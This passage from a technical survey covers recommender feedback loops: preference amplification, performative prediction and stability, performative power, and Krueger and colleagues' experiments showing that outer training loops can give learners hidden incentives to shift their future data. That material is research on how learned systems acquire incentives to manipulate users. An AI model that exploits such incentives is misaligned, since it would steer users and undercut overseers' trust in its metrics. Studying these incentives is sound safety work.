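Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticize Jiang's model for treating items as independent, because real recommenders generalize from one item to similar ones. They define preference amplification as the narrowing of a user's interest towards recommended content, and study it in a system based on matrix factorization. This common method describes each user by a list of numbers *u* and each item by a list *x*, and scores the match as *s* = *u*ᵀ*x*. The predicted chance that the user likes the item is *φ*(*s*), where *φ* is the same S-shaped function as before. The system shows items with probability proportional to *e*^(*βs*), so a larger *β* concentrates its choices on the top scores. After each response, it adjusts *u* to reduce its prediction error.

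The key assumption is that the user's true liking is always more extreme than the system's estimate. For a positive score, the true chance of liking the item is

*φ*(*s*) + *γ*(1 − *φ*(*s*))*r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) ≈ 2.33*se*^(−*s*²).

The constant *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily recommendations sway the user. For negative scores, a matching formula makes the true chance lower than the estimate. When the score and *γ* are both 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance, but the true chance is 79%. The system learns from the user's responses and raises the score, but under the assumption, the true chance is then higher than the new estimate too.

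Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary along every feature, the only user vector that further training would leave unchanged is *u* = 0, which gives every item a 50% chance. From any other starting point, the length of *u* increases with every update. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because the model defines the user's true taste in terms of the system's estimate, so there is no independent taste at which the estimate could settle. If the system mistakenly scores a reader as fond of politics, the reader in this model is fond of politics, and more so than the system predicts.

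They also claim that if the item features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero at each update. The proof treats one matrix as an identity matrix, which is correct only if there are exactly as many items as features. The model assumes far more items than features, so a single item's score can fall even while the user vector grows. The general pattern still appeared in simulations with artificial items, MovieLens films and Yahoo songs. The average predicted chance moved towards one for items with positive scores and towards zero for the rest. Slower updates to *u* weakened the effect.

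The researchers also tried a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users who saw borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and they left a similar group alone for comparison. Over three weeks, users in the first group saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

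### Tastes that turn towards the recommended item

In the models of Jiang and Kalimeris, interests become stronger without limit. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, rule this out by giving the user's taste *p* and each item *q* a fixed length of one, so that only their directions matter. The user's affinity for an item is *p*ᵀ*q*, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each showing, the new taste is

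*p* + *η*(*p*ᵀ*q*)*q*, rescaled to length one,

where *η* > 0 measures how sensitive the user is. The taste turns towards items the user likes and away from those they dislike. Unlike Jiang's model, this one leaves out boredom, as every item that the user likes becomes more appealing each time it appears.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the system always shows the same item, the user's taste converges to that item if the initial affinity is positive, and to its exact opposite if it is negative. With a constant *η*, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between taste and item by 1 + *η*. For example, if *η* is 0.1 and the angle starts at 60 degrees (an affinity of 0.5), then after 20 showings the angle is about 14 degrees and the affinity is 0.97.

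A recommender in this model needs little accuracy to perform well. If it repeatedly shows a user any item they like even slightly, the total affinity it loses compared with a perfect match stays below a fixed number, however long it runs. If it instead always picks the item closest to each user's taste, everyone who starts near the same item ends up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. This differs from polarization because users can collapse onto many different items, but the variation among users around each item disappears.

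Mixing items can let a system recommend things people like without changing their tastes. Showing the best match every time moves a user's taste towards that item, unless it already matches perfectly. Suppose instead that a user's taste lies midway between two items, 30 degrees from each. If the system shows each item half of the time, the two pulls cancel on average, and the affinity stays at about 0.87. A myopic recommender would upset this balance with its first recommendation, because whichever item it showed would become the better match and rank first the next time too.

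The items in the mix also have to be fairly close to the user's taste. If the two items were 60 degrees away on either side, any small lean towards one of them would grow. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, with a suitable mix, a user's taste is very likely to converge to its starting point if the system knows that point and the user becomes less sensitive with each showing. If sensitivity stays constant, the taste keeps fluctuating.

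### Users who resist, and users who leave

Several recent models give people a lasting opinion of their own that pulls them back. In the model of Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a user starts with an innate opinion *x*₀ between −1 and 1, and the platform keeps recommending content with a fixed stance *u*. Without social influence, a click changes the user's current opinion *x* to

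*αx*₀ + *βx* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*u*.

If the user doesn't click, the last term drops out and the other two weights scale up to add to one. The opinion of a user who always clicks settles at a fixed point between *x*₀ and *u*. For example, if *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.2, the innate opinion is 0 and the recommended stance is 1, the opinion settles at 0.625, so recommendations move it only part of the way to the recommended stance.

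Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare this passive user with a reactive one, who becomes less likely to click each time their opinion has moved too far from where it started. They prove that if constant clicking would push the opinion past the user's tolerance, the chance of a click falls to zero with probability one. The opinion then returns to its innate value if there is no social influence, but if there is, the platform can still affect the user through friends who keep clicking. The fall to zero depends on the assumption that the user never becomes more willing to click again. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), an earlier version for a single user, describes a strategy that lets the user keep clicking at a moderate rate while limiting the change in opinion.

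Whether resistance is worthwhile depends on how much the user values the content. Suppose the user gives weight *λ* to the benefit of clicking, which is 1 per click, and 1 − *λ* to staying close to their original opinion. In the example, constant clicking gives a long-run payoff of *λ* − 0.625(1 − *λ*), and eventually stopping gives zero, so resistance is better in the long run if *λ* is below about 0.38.

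Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, also assume that users hold on to their initial opinions to some extent. They prove that if users have no social ties and creators never change their views, a recommender that always picks the creator whose views are closest to the user's keeps each user with the same creator, and the user's opinion moves steadily closer to that creator's. The user's attachment to their initial opinion keeps the two opinions from fully matching. When users do have social ties, their friends' opinions can counteract this pull. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, basing recommendations on the average opinion of people up to three links away in each user's network made clusters of opinion much less distinct while still giving users content fairly close to their own views.

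Davidson and Ye (2025) use only simulations in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*. The simulated users can like, dislike or ignore a video, and the longer they watch it, the more it changes their opinion. Populations that began with mostly neutral opinions were more likely to become polarized, while those already polarized did not become more so. Promoting viral content reduced polarization. These results apply to the simulated users, and experiments are needed to test whether real people respond this way.

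*Stay or Stray* (2026) instead keeps every user's tastes fixed. Its users belong to a majority or a minority group, and they visit less if the recommendations suit them badly. The model and its audience then change together, as in the sampling loop that Pagan and colleagues describe.

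## Where repeated retraining settles

The retraining loop could keep changing both the model and the users, or it could reach a model that further retraining leaves unchanged. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the loop settles. A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, if a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, the higher rate makes the default more likely.

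### A model that fits the clicks it causes

The theory describes the effect of a model by a distribution map, *D*(*θ*). This is the distribution of the data that users produce once the platform deploys a model with parameters *θ*. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Here *z* is one observation, such as a user's features and whether they clicked, and *ℓ* is the loss. Changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training accounts only for the change in predictions, because it uses a fixed log.

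Suppose a recommender consists of a single number *q*, its predicted click rate for political stories. When *q* is higher, the feed displays these stories more prominently and readers click on them more, so the true click rate becomes 0.3 + 0.5*q*. The loss is the squared error (*y* − *q*)², where *y* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Squared error on a log is lowest when *q* equals the click rate in that log, so each retraining sets *q* to the click rate that the previous *q* produced.

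| Deployed prediction *q* | Resulting click rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.2475 |
| 0.60 (stable model) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimum) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Starting from *q* = 0, retraining gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on towards 0.6. It settles there because a prediction of 60% produces a click rate of 60%. The model with *q* = 0.6 is the performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces. The click rate has doubled from 30% to 60%, although each training run only matched *q* to the log and none rewarded a higher click rate.

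The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. If the click rate is *p* and the model predicts *q*, the loss is the variance of the clicks, *p*(1 − *p*), which remains even when the prediction is exactly right, plus the squared error, (*p* − *q*)². With *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*, the two parts add up to 0.30 − 0.1*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1. This model overpredicts, since readers click only 80% of the time, and the error adds 0.04 to the loss. But clicks are easier to predict at a rate of 80% than at 60%, and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16, which more than makes up for the error.

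Even if engineers started at the optimum, *q* = 1, retraining would move *q* to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and back towards 0.6. If performance means the loss after readers have responded, there is an incentive to make readers more predictable. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, ordinary retraining keeps this incentive hidden, but an optimizer that compared deployed models by their results could find it.

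A stable model's predictions therefore fit the users as the system has shaped them, but those users may have changed and may be no better off. Engineers who audit the model will find it perfectly calibrated, but they can't tell from its log that readers would click half as often under a different model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find predictors that shape outcomes while making predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. *D*(*θ*) also doesn't distinguish extra clicks caused by the more prominent display from those caused by a lasting new taste for politics.

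### Why retraining converges

Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity *ε* limits how strongly the data respond to a change of model:

*W*₁(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε*‖*θ* − *θ*′‖.

*W*₁ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For clicks, it is the difference between the two click rates, so *ε* is 0.5 in the example. The smoothness *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. The strong convexity *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards. For the squared error (*y* − *q*)², *β* and *γ* are both 2.

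Perdomo and colleagues prove that if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the example this factor is 0.5, and the distance to the stable prediction of 0.6 halves each time. After six retrainings the prediction is within 0.01 of it.

The proof compares two models a distance *d* apart. When the platform deploys them, the data they generate differ by at most *εd*. Engineers then retrain each model on its own data. The slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most *βεd* at any point, and because both curves bend upwards at a rate of at least *γ*, their lowest points are at most *βεd*/*γ* apart. If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, the retrained models are closer together than the original two. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the same model from any starting point.

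Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and the model's parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data depend on the model.

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a stable model and an optimum:

‖*θ*_PO − *θ*_PS‖ ≤ 2*L*_z*ε*/*γ*,

where *θ*_PO is the optimum, *θ*_PS is the stable model and *L*_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the example *L*_z is 1, so the limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. To see where the limit comes from, take a prediction that is *d* away from 0.6. On the readers that the stable model produces, its loss is higher by *d*². Deploying it would also move the click rate by 0.5*d*, which can lower the loss by at most 0.5*d*. The optimum can't lose more than it gains, so *d*² ≤ 0.5*d*, which means that *d*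 is at most 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude from this bound that a stable model approximately minimizes the performative risk. This is reassuring only if users respond weakly. If the click rate were 0.1 + 0.8*q*, retraining would still converge, because *εβ*/*γ* would be 0.8, but the stable prediction would be 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25, the highest of any prediction between 0 and 1. The lowest loss is 0.10, at predictions of 0 and 1, which are both half the range of possible predictions away from the stable one. A system that optimized performative risk would therefore do equally well by pushing the click rate down to 10% or up to 90%, because users who almost never click are as predictable as users who almost always do.

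### Users who remember, and a world that changes anyway

With a fixed distribution map, the data depend only on the current model. Real users also carry the effects of earlier ones. To allow for this, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, use a transition map,

*d*ₜ = Tr(*d*ₜ₋₁; *θ*ₜ),

in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. The loop comes to rest at a stable pair, where the model leaves the users as they are and retraining leaves the model as it is.

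One of their examples is geometric decay, in which the new data mix a share 1 − *δ* of the old data with a share *δ* of the response to the current model. If *δ* is 0.2, the click rate in the political example moves a fifth of the way from its old value to 0.3 + 0.5*q* in each round. Retraining still leads to 60%, but the remaining distance shrinks by a tenth each time instead of by half. Starting from a click rate of 30%, it takes 33 retrainings to get within one percentage point, compared with five for readers without memory. After five retrainings the rate has reached about 42%, so measuring the effect then would miss more than half of the eventual rise.

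Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if *ε*(1 + *β*/*γ*) < 1, where *ε* now limits the response to the previous data as well as to the model. They also show that the weaker condition of Perdomo and colleagues isn't enough here. In their counterexample, which uses squared error, each retraining multiplies the gap between successive models by 2*ε*. Retraining therefore fails to converge if *ε* is above 0.5, although the weaker condition allows any value below 1.

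The new condition excludes most users with long memories. Since *β* is never smaller than *γ*, the condition requires *ε* to be below 0.5, and under geometric decay *ε* is at least 1 − *δ*. The theorem therefore covers geometric decay only if more than half of the past influence fades between one retraining and the next. For a feed that retrains daily, most of yesterday's influence on a user would have to wear off by today. A loop can still be stable without meeting the condition. Retraining converges for the readers with a *δ* of 0.2, who don't meet it.

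Brown and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants adapted to its model in three groups, each after a different delay. Except when applicants responded very strongly, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing. If recommenders behave similarly, a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence that the loop has settled.

Elections, seasons and new competitors also change click rates, whatever the recommender does. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both sources of change:

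*D*ₜ(*θ*) = (1 − *α*ₜ)*D*(*θ*) + *α*ₜ*P*ₜ.

*P*ₜ is the part of the data that the model doesn't influence, and *α*ₜ is its share. Suppose a fifth of the clicks and non-clicks in the political log come from visitors who arrive through a search engine and ignore the feed's ranking. If these visitors click on 30% of stories, the stable prediction for the whole log is 50%. If an election raises their click rate to 90%, the stable prediction rises to 70%, even though the formula for the feed's influence on its regular readers hasn't changed.

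Outside influence makes each retraining step more stable because it reduces the factor *εβ*/*γ* by a share *α*, in this case from 0.5 to 0.4. But the stable point may now keep moving. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using each round's stable model, is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the total distance the stable point travels. They tested this on credit records of 30,000 people with simulated responses. A larger outside share increased the extra loss when the outside data changed randomly every round, and reduced it when the data stayed constant.

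Engineers cannot estimate *α* from how fast a frozen model goes stale. To separate the model's effect from that of outside conditions, they would have to vary the model while those conditions stay the same.

### Where a ranked feed breaks the assumptions

The sensitivity condition requires that a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Rankings can violate it because two items swap places as soon as one score passes the other. For example, a story might get the top slot if its predicted click rate is above a rival's 30%, and readers might click on it 45% of the time there and 15% of the time further down. If the model ignores position, predictions of 45% and 15% are both stable under retraining. Two stories that readers like equally would then end up at 45% and 15% if their initial predictions were 31% and 29%.

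There may also be no stable prediction. If readers tire of stories in the top slot and click on 20% of them, but click on 50% after a rest, retraining alternates between predicting 20% and 50%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such a loop self-negating, as opposed to self-fulfilling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) mentions a traffic forecast that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

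These jumps may matter less in a large feed. If the score gaps between competing stories vary widely, a small change in the model swaps the order of only a few pairs, and the data as a whole change gradually, but if many gaps are tiny, it can swap a great many. It is hard to determine empirically which case describes a given platform. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone its sensitivity, and they recommend reading their guarantees as conditional.

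Requiring strong convexity is also a problem. The loss of a neural network can have many separate low points, and two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with the second difficulty by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Its convergence result still needs a smoothness condition on how the data change with those predictions, so the problem of jumps remains. The convexity problem also affects much simpler models. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that neither the usual log loss for clicks nor the squared error of a linear model is strongly convex for every data point, unless engineers add a penalty for large parameters.

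Even where a stable model exists, it fits only the logged data. A greedy feed that dropped a good topic after an unlucky start can count as performatively stable, although it is wrong about what readers like.

There is little evidence from live systems that repeated retraining converges. In an experiment on the YouTube Music homepage, the system counteracted a disturbance, as it would near a stable point. But retraining was only part of the cause, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

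### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo found a way to do without any assumption about how users respond, at the price of a weaker kind of stability. Their result applies to learning algorithms with low regret. After *T* rounds, the regret is

Σ*ℓ*(*z*ₜ; *θ*ₜ) − min_*θ* Σ*ℓ*(*z*ₜ; *θ*),

the total loss of the models that the platform actually used, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. An algorithm has no regret, in the technical sense, if this difference divided by *T* goes to zero whatever data arrive.

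Suppose the platform picks one of its *T* past models at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable in expectation up to an error of regret/*T*, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no fixed model would have an average loss lower by more than that amount. The proof mainly uses the fact that no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data point. Users who only react to the model can't cause more regret than such an opponent. The differences between the loss on the sampled data and the expected loss average out to zero.

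Retraining has this property if the loss is strongly convex and engineers train on the whole history instead of only the latest round. The error is then at most *G*²(1 + log *T*)/(2*γT*), where *G* is the steepest slope of the loss. For the readers who tire of stories in the top slot, training on the whole history moves the prediction towards 30%. The story then spends about two thirds of the rounds in the top slot, with a click rate of 20%, and one third further down, with a click rate of 50%, so the average is 30%, as predicted. The prediction settles, but the story keeps moving in and out of the top slot, and its click rate keeps switching between 20% and 50%.

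A version of the theorem covers users who remember every model they have encountered. As long as the loss is bounded, the average loss of the deployed models approaches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This would hold even if users' interests drifted without limit, as they do in Jiang and colleagues' model.

Farina and Perdomo present their result as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is true of the model's predictions, which match the data on average. But the result does not rule out a runaway change in users, because the comparison takes the data as given and leaves out what users would have done under other models. As Farina and Perdomo acknowledge, earlier work had found cases in which stable solutions maximize the performative risk, as the prediction of 0.5 does when the click rate is 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The algorithms they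 work out guarantees for also use convex losses, which excludes the neural networks in most large feeds.

Randomizing over models also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when *εβ*/*γ* is above 1. That makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no one knows an efficient general method.

### How far a platform can move its users

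All of these results depend on how strongly users respond to the system. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this without modelling the whole loop. They define a platform's performative power as

*P* = sup_*f* (1/*n*) Σ_*u* E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))].

Here *z*(*u*) is the current behaviour of user *u*, *z*_*f*(*u*) is what that behaviour would be if the platform took action *f*, and *n* is the number of users. Power is the largest average change that any available action could cause. In the political example, the stable feed has a click rate of 60%. The platform could lower the rate to 30% or raise it to 80% by choosing another prediction. The larger change is 30 percentage points, so the platform's power over the click rate is 0.3.

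Hardt and colleagues use this measure to distinguish learning from steering. A platform learns if it picks the best model for the data it already has, and steers if it also accounts for how the model will change the data. They prove that the performative risk of the learned model exceeds the optimum by at most 4*L*_z*P*, so a platform with almost no power can gain almost nothing from steering. The bound is less informative for a powerful platform. With a power of 0.3 and an *L*_z of 1, it is 1.2, which is more than the largest possible squared error, while the actual gain from steering is 0.04. High power is evidence that a platform could move its users, but not that it would benefit from doing so or that it is doing so.

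Competition can reduce a firm's power. Hardt and colleagues study a market in which people change their features to be accepted by a firm's classifier. A monopolist has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to each person. With two competing firms, each firm's power drops to zero in equilibrium. But this result depends on people always choosing the firm with the better offer, and someone whose friends and viewing history are all on one platform may not do so.

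Researchers can find a lower limit on a platform's power from the effect of any single action, without knowing the algorithm. Hardt and colleagues suggest swapping the top two items on each user's screen. If the two items' scores are close, a small change to the scoring function would swap them for every user. If the swap cut the share of users who consume the original top item from 45% to 35%, the platform's power over consumption would be at least 0.1. This assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect what another consumes.

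Such a test measures only how exposure affects consumption, and users might return to their old choices as soon as the original order came back. The definition is broader, since *z* can stand for any behaviour, such as the time someone spends on a genre or the kind of videos a creator makes. To measure a platform's power over preferences, researchers would have to choose a *z* that the feed doesn't directly control and record it long enough after the change to see whether the effect lasts.

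## Experiments on hidden incentives to change users

A platform can have great power to change its users' behaviour even if its training methods never exploit that power. Krueger and colleagues used simulations to find out which methods do exploit it. They built three small environments in which a learner can improve its later results by changing the data it will face, but gains no immediate benefit from doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019.

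The first two environments are "unit tests", named after the checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. The behaviour that the incentive rewards is so simple that, if the incentive is revealed to a learner, a lack of data or capacity shouldn't keep the learner from finding that behaviour. A learner passes only if it ignores the incentive.

### Population-based training

The main outer loop in the experiments is population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every *T* training steps, it scores all the learners and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The copies include both the parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the settings of the training process, such as the learning rate. The algorithm then makes small random changes to every learner's settings.

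Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training gives the outer loop more control than most methods of tuning a training process. It can copy a learner's behaviour directly, many times in one run, whereas methods that only adjust the learning rate can affect that behaviour only indirectly. In both unit tests, population-based training scores each learner only on its performance in the last step of the interval, so neither the inner nor the outer loop is explicitly rewarded for future results.

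This kind of outer loop is still used outside toy experiments. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to groups of eight copies of a language model. The paper compares the full method's performance with that of variants in which the copies never inherit each other's weights, but this comparison does not examine hidden incentives.

### A bad prediction that makes the next one easier

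The first unit test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The variance of *y*₂ is always 1. The variance of *y*₁ is normally *σ*², but it drops to zero for one step if the learner's previous prediction for *y*₂ was above 0.5.

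A learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of *σ*² + 1 per step. If it instead predicts just above 0.5 for *y*₂, it adds 0.25 to its current loss and removes *σ*² from its loss at the next step. Doing this at every step gives a long-run loss of about 1.25 per step, which is better than always predicting zero if *σ*² > 0.25. With *σ*² = 1, for example, the loss falls from 2 to 1.25. If the learner discounted the next step by a factor *γ*, the condition would be *γσ*² > 0.25, which a myopic learner (*γ* = 0) never meets.

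Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, which always moves the prediction for *y*₂ back towards zero. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5.

Random fluctuations can produce learners that the outer loop favours. Suppose each update moves the prediction for *y*₂ a fifth of the way towards the latest value of *y*₂. The prediction then fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.33 and is above 0.5 about 7% of the time. When a learner's prediction is above 0.5, it was also above 0.5 one step earlier about half of the time, and in those cases the learner currently has no error on *y*₁. If *σ*² is 1, this reduces the average loss by more than the extra error on *y*₂ increases it. The outer loop will therefore tend to copy learners whose predictions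 are above 0.5, even though it measures only the present loss.

### A game against the previous round

The second unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It chooses to cooperate or defect in each round without observing what it did in the last one. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
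| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating adds 1 point to the next round's reward. A learner that cooperates in a share *c* of rounds earns (*c* − 1)/2 per round on average, from −0.5 for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation. A learner that values the next round's reward at more than half of the current round's does best to cooperate. A fully myopic learner should defect, which counts as passing this test.

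In a news feed, cooperating would mean showing a story that gets fewer clicks today but leaves readers more likely to click tomorrow. This might be good or bad for readers. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because it shows that a supposedly myopic training method has produced behaviour that is rewarded only later.

The learner's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop trains it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. With a discount factor of zero and no outer loop, learners almost always learned to defect.

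With population-based training, many learners cooperated instead. In tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation increased with larger populations and shorter intervals between outer-loop steps. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for the outer loop to copy. A shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy them before the inner loop trains them to defect.

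The experiments also varied how cooperating affected the immediate reward. In some runs cooperating did not reduce it, and in others cooperating increased it. These runs help distinguish a systematic bias towards future rewards from cooperation caused by chance or incomplete training.

### How the outer loop rewards cooperation

One explanation is that an outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to maximize the sum of its rewards over the last *T* rounds. If the first round's starting point is fixed, a learner that cooperates throughout the interval loses *T*/2 points and gains *T* − 1. The net result is negative for one round, zero for two, and positive for three or more. In the experiment, cooperation appeared only when *T*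 was greater than 1.

This can't explain the results of population-based training, which produced cooperation even with an interval of one round. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, the correlation between a learner's current policy and the situation it has already created. A learner that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward is likely to be higher. For example, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns −0.05 in an average round, while one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. If the outer loop compares the two on a single round, the more cooperative one has the higher reward 81% of the time, so the outer loop can favour it without any information about the future.

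The paper's appendix illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. There is no inner loop, and the best agent replaces the worst after each round. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two rounds and say that the cycle then repeats, but applying the same rules to later rounds gives a different outcome.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Each of the others | What the copying does |
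|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2, which will now defect |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1, but both already defect |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1, which already cooperates |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2, which already cooperates |
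| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All five cooperate |

Defection spreads briefly, because the first defection after a period of cooperation earns the highest possible reward. It then dies out, because defectors soon play against their own earlier defections. In the full experiment, the inner loop keeps training learners to defect, so the result depends on whether copying removes defectors faster than training produces them.

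### Cooperation without an outer loop

If the second mechanism works through correlation alone, a learning method with no outer loop might also fail the test. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, one such method, can fail it. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of zero, the estimate in this test is the average reward that followed the action. The learner can't observe its previous move, so it keeps only two averages, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It explored 10% of the time.

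If each action followed cooperation half of the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would correctly estimate that defecting gives the higher immediate reward. But in periods when it mostly cooperates, cooperation usually follows cooperation and gives a reward of 0, while in periods when it mostly defects, defection usually follows defection and gives −0.5. When the learner pools these periods, cooperating can look at least as good as defecting. This is ordinary confounding, since each average partly reflects the conditions in which the learner tended to choose that action.

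REINFORCE avoids this problem because it learns from actions it has just drawn from its current policy. At any given moment, the chance of cooperating is the same after cooperation as after defection, so the previous move doesn't bias the comparison.

In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated in 80–90% of rounds. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten learners mostly cooperated and 20 learned to defect. The cooperators' estimates for both actions stayed at around −0.07, which fits the observed rate of cooperation. If both actions average −0.07, so does the learner's overall reward, and setting (*c* − 1)/2 equal to −0.07 gives a *c* of 0.86.

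These learners never settled on cooperation for good. When one defected at random after a run of cooperation, it earned 0.5, which raised its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate overtook the one for cooperating, the learner defected repeatedly, earning −0.5 a round from the second defection onwards. This lowered the estimate, and the learner went back to cooperating. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they haven't proved that it would last forever.

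The Q-learning result also depended on how the learner was initialised. The researchers gave it an artificial memory of having earned −0.5 by defecting, and they set the state before the first round to cooperation. Without these settings, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect Q-learning to fail often.

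Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) provide some theory for this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, which studies environments where the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as its action. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or the box plus a smaller sure sum. A predictor has filled the box only if they expected the person to take it alone. In this paper's version, taking only the box earns 10 if the predictor expected that and 0 otherwise, while taking both earns 15 if the predictor expected the person to take only the box and 5 otherwise. Adding 1 to every reward in Krueger's game and then multiplying by 10 gives the same numbers. The only difference is that Krueger's rewards depend on the last move instead of the policy, which hardly matters while the policy stays the same.

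Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the learner follows that policy. Always defecting is ratifiable, because cooperating once would earn the learner −1 instead of −0.5. Always cooperating is not, because defecting once would earn it 0.5 instead of 0. They prove that if a learner like this keeps trying every action but explores less and less, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, so it cannot converge to constant cooperation. However, their conditions don't rule out a learner that cooperates almost all of the time without ever converging.

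*Commit to the Bit* (2026) describes a related weakness of Q-learning when a learner observes only part of its situation. Situations with different values can look the same to the learner, so it has no single correct value to learn.

Whether cooperation counts as a failure depends on what the designers want. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns the most, so Bell and colleagues consider a learner's inability to converge to it a shortcoming. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning the values of actions. An agent that did this well would presumably cooperate in Krueger's game, which would make it a poor choice for a recommender that is supposed to ignore its influence on future clicks.

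### A simulated news recommender

The third environment is a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type *x* has a loyalty *g*(*x*) and an interest *W*(*x*, *a*) in each type of article *a*. The probability that the next visitor is of type *x* is proportional to *e*^(*g*(*x*)). The recommender chooses one type of article for the top position, and the visitor clicks on an article of type *b* with probability proportional to *e*^(*W*(*x*, *b*)).

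If the top article is of type *a*, the visit changes that user type in two ways:

*g*(*x*) rises by *α*₁*W*(*x*, *a*), and

*W*(*x*, *a*) rises by *α*₂, after which all of the type's interests are rescaled so that their squares add up to 1.

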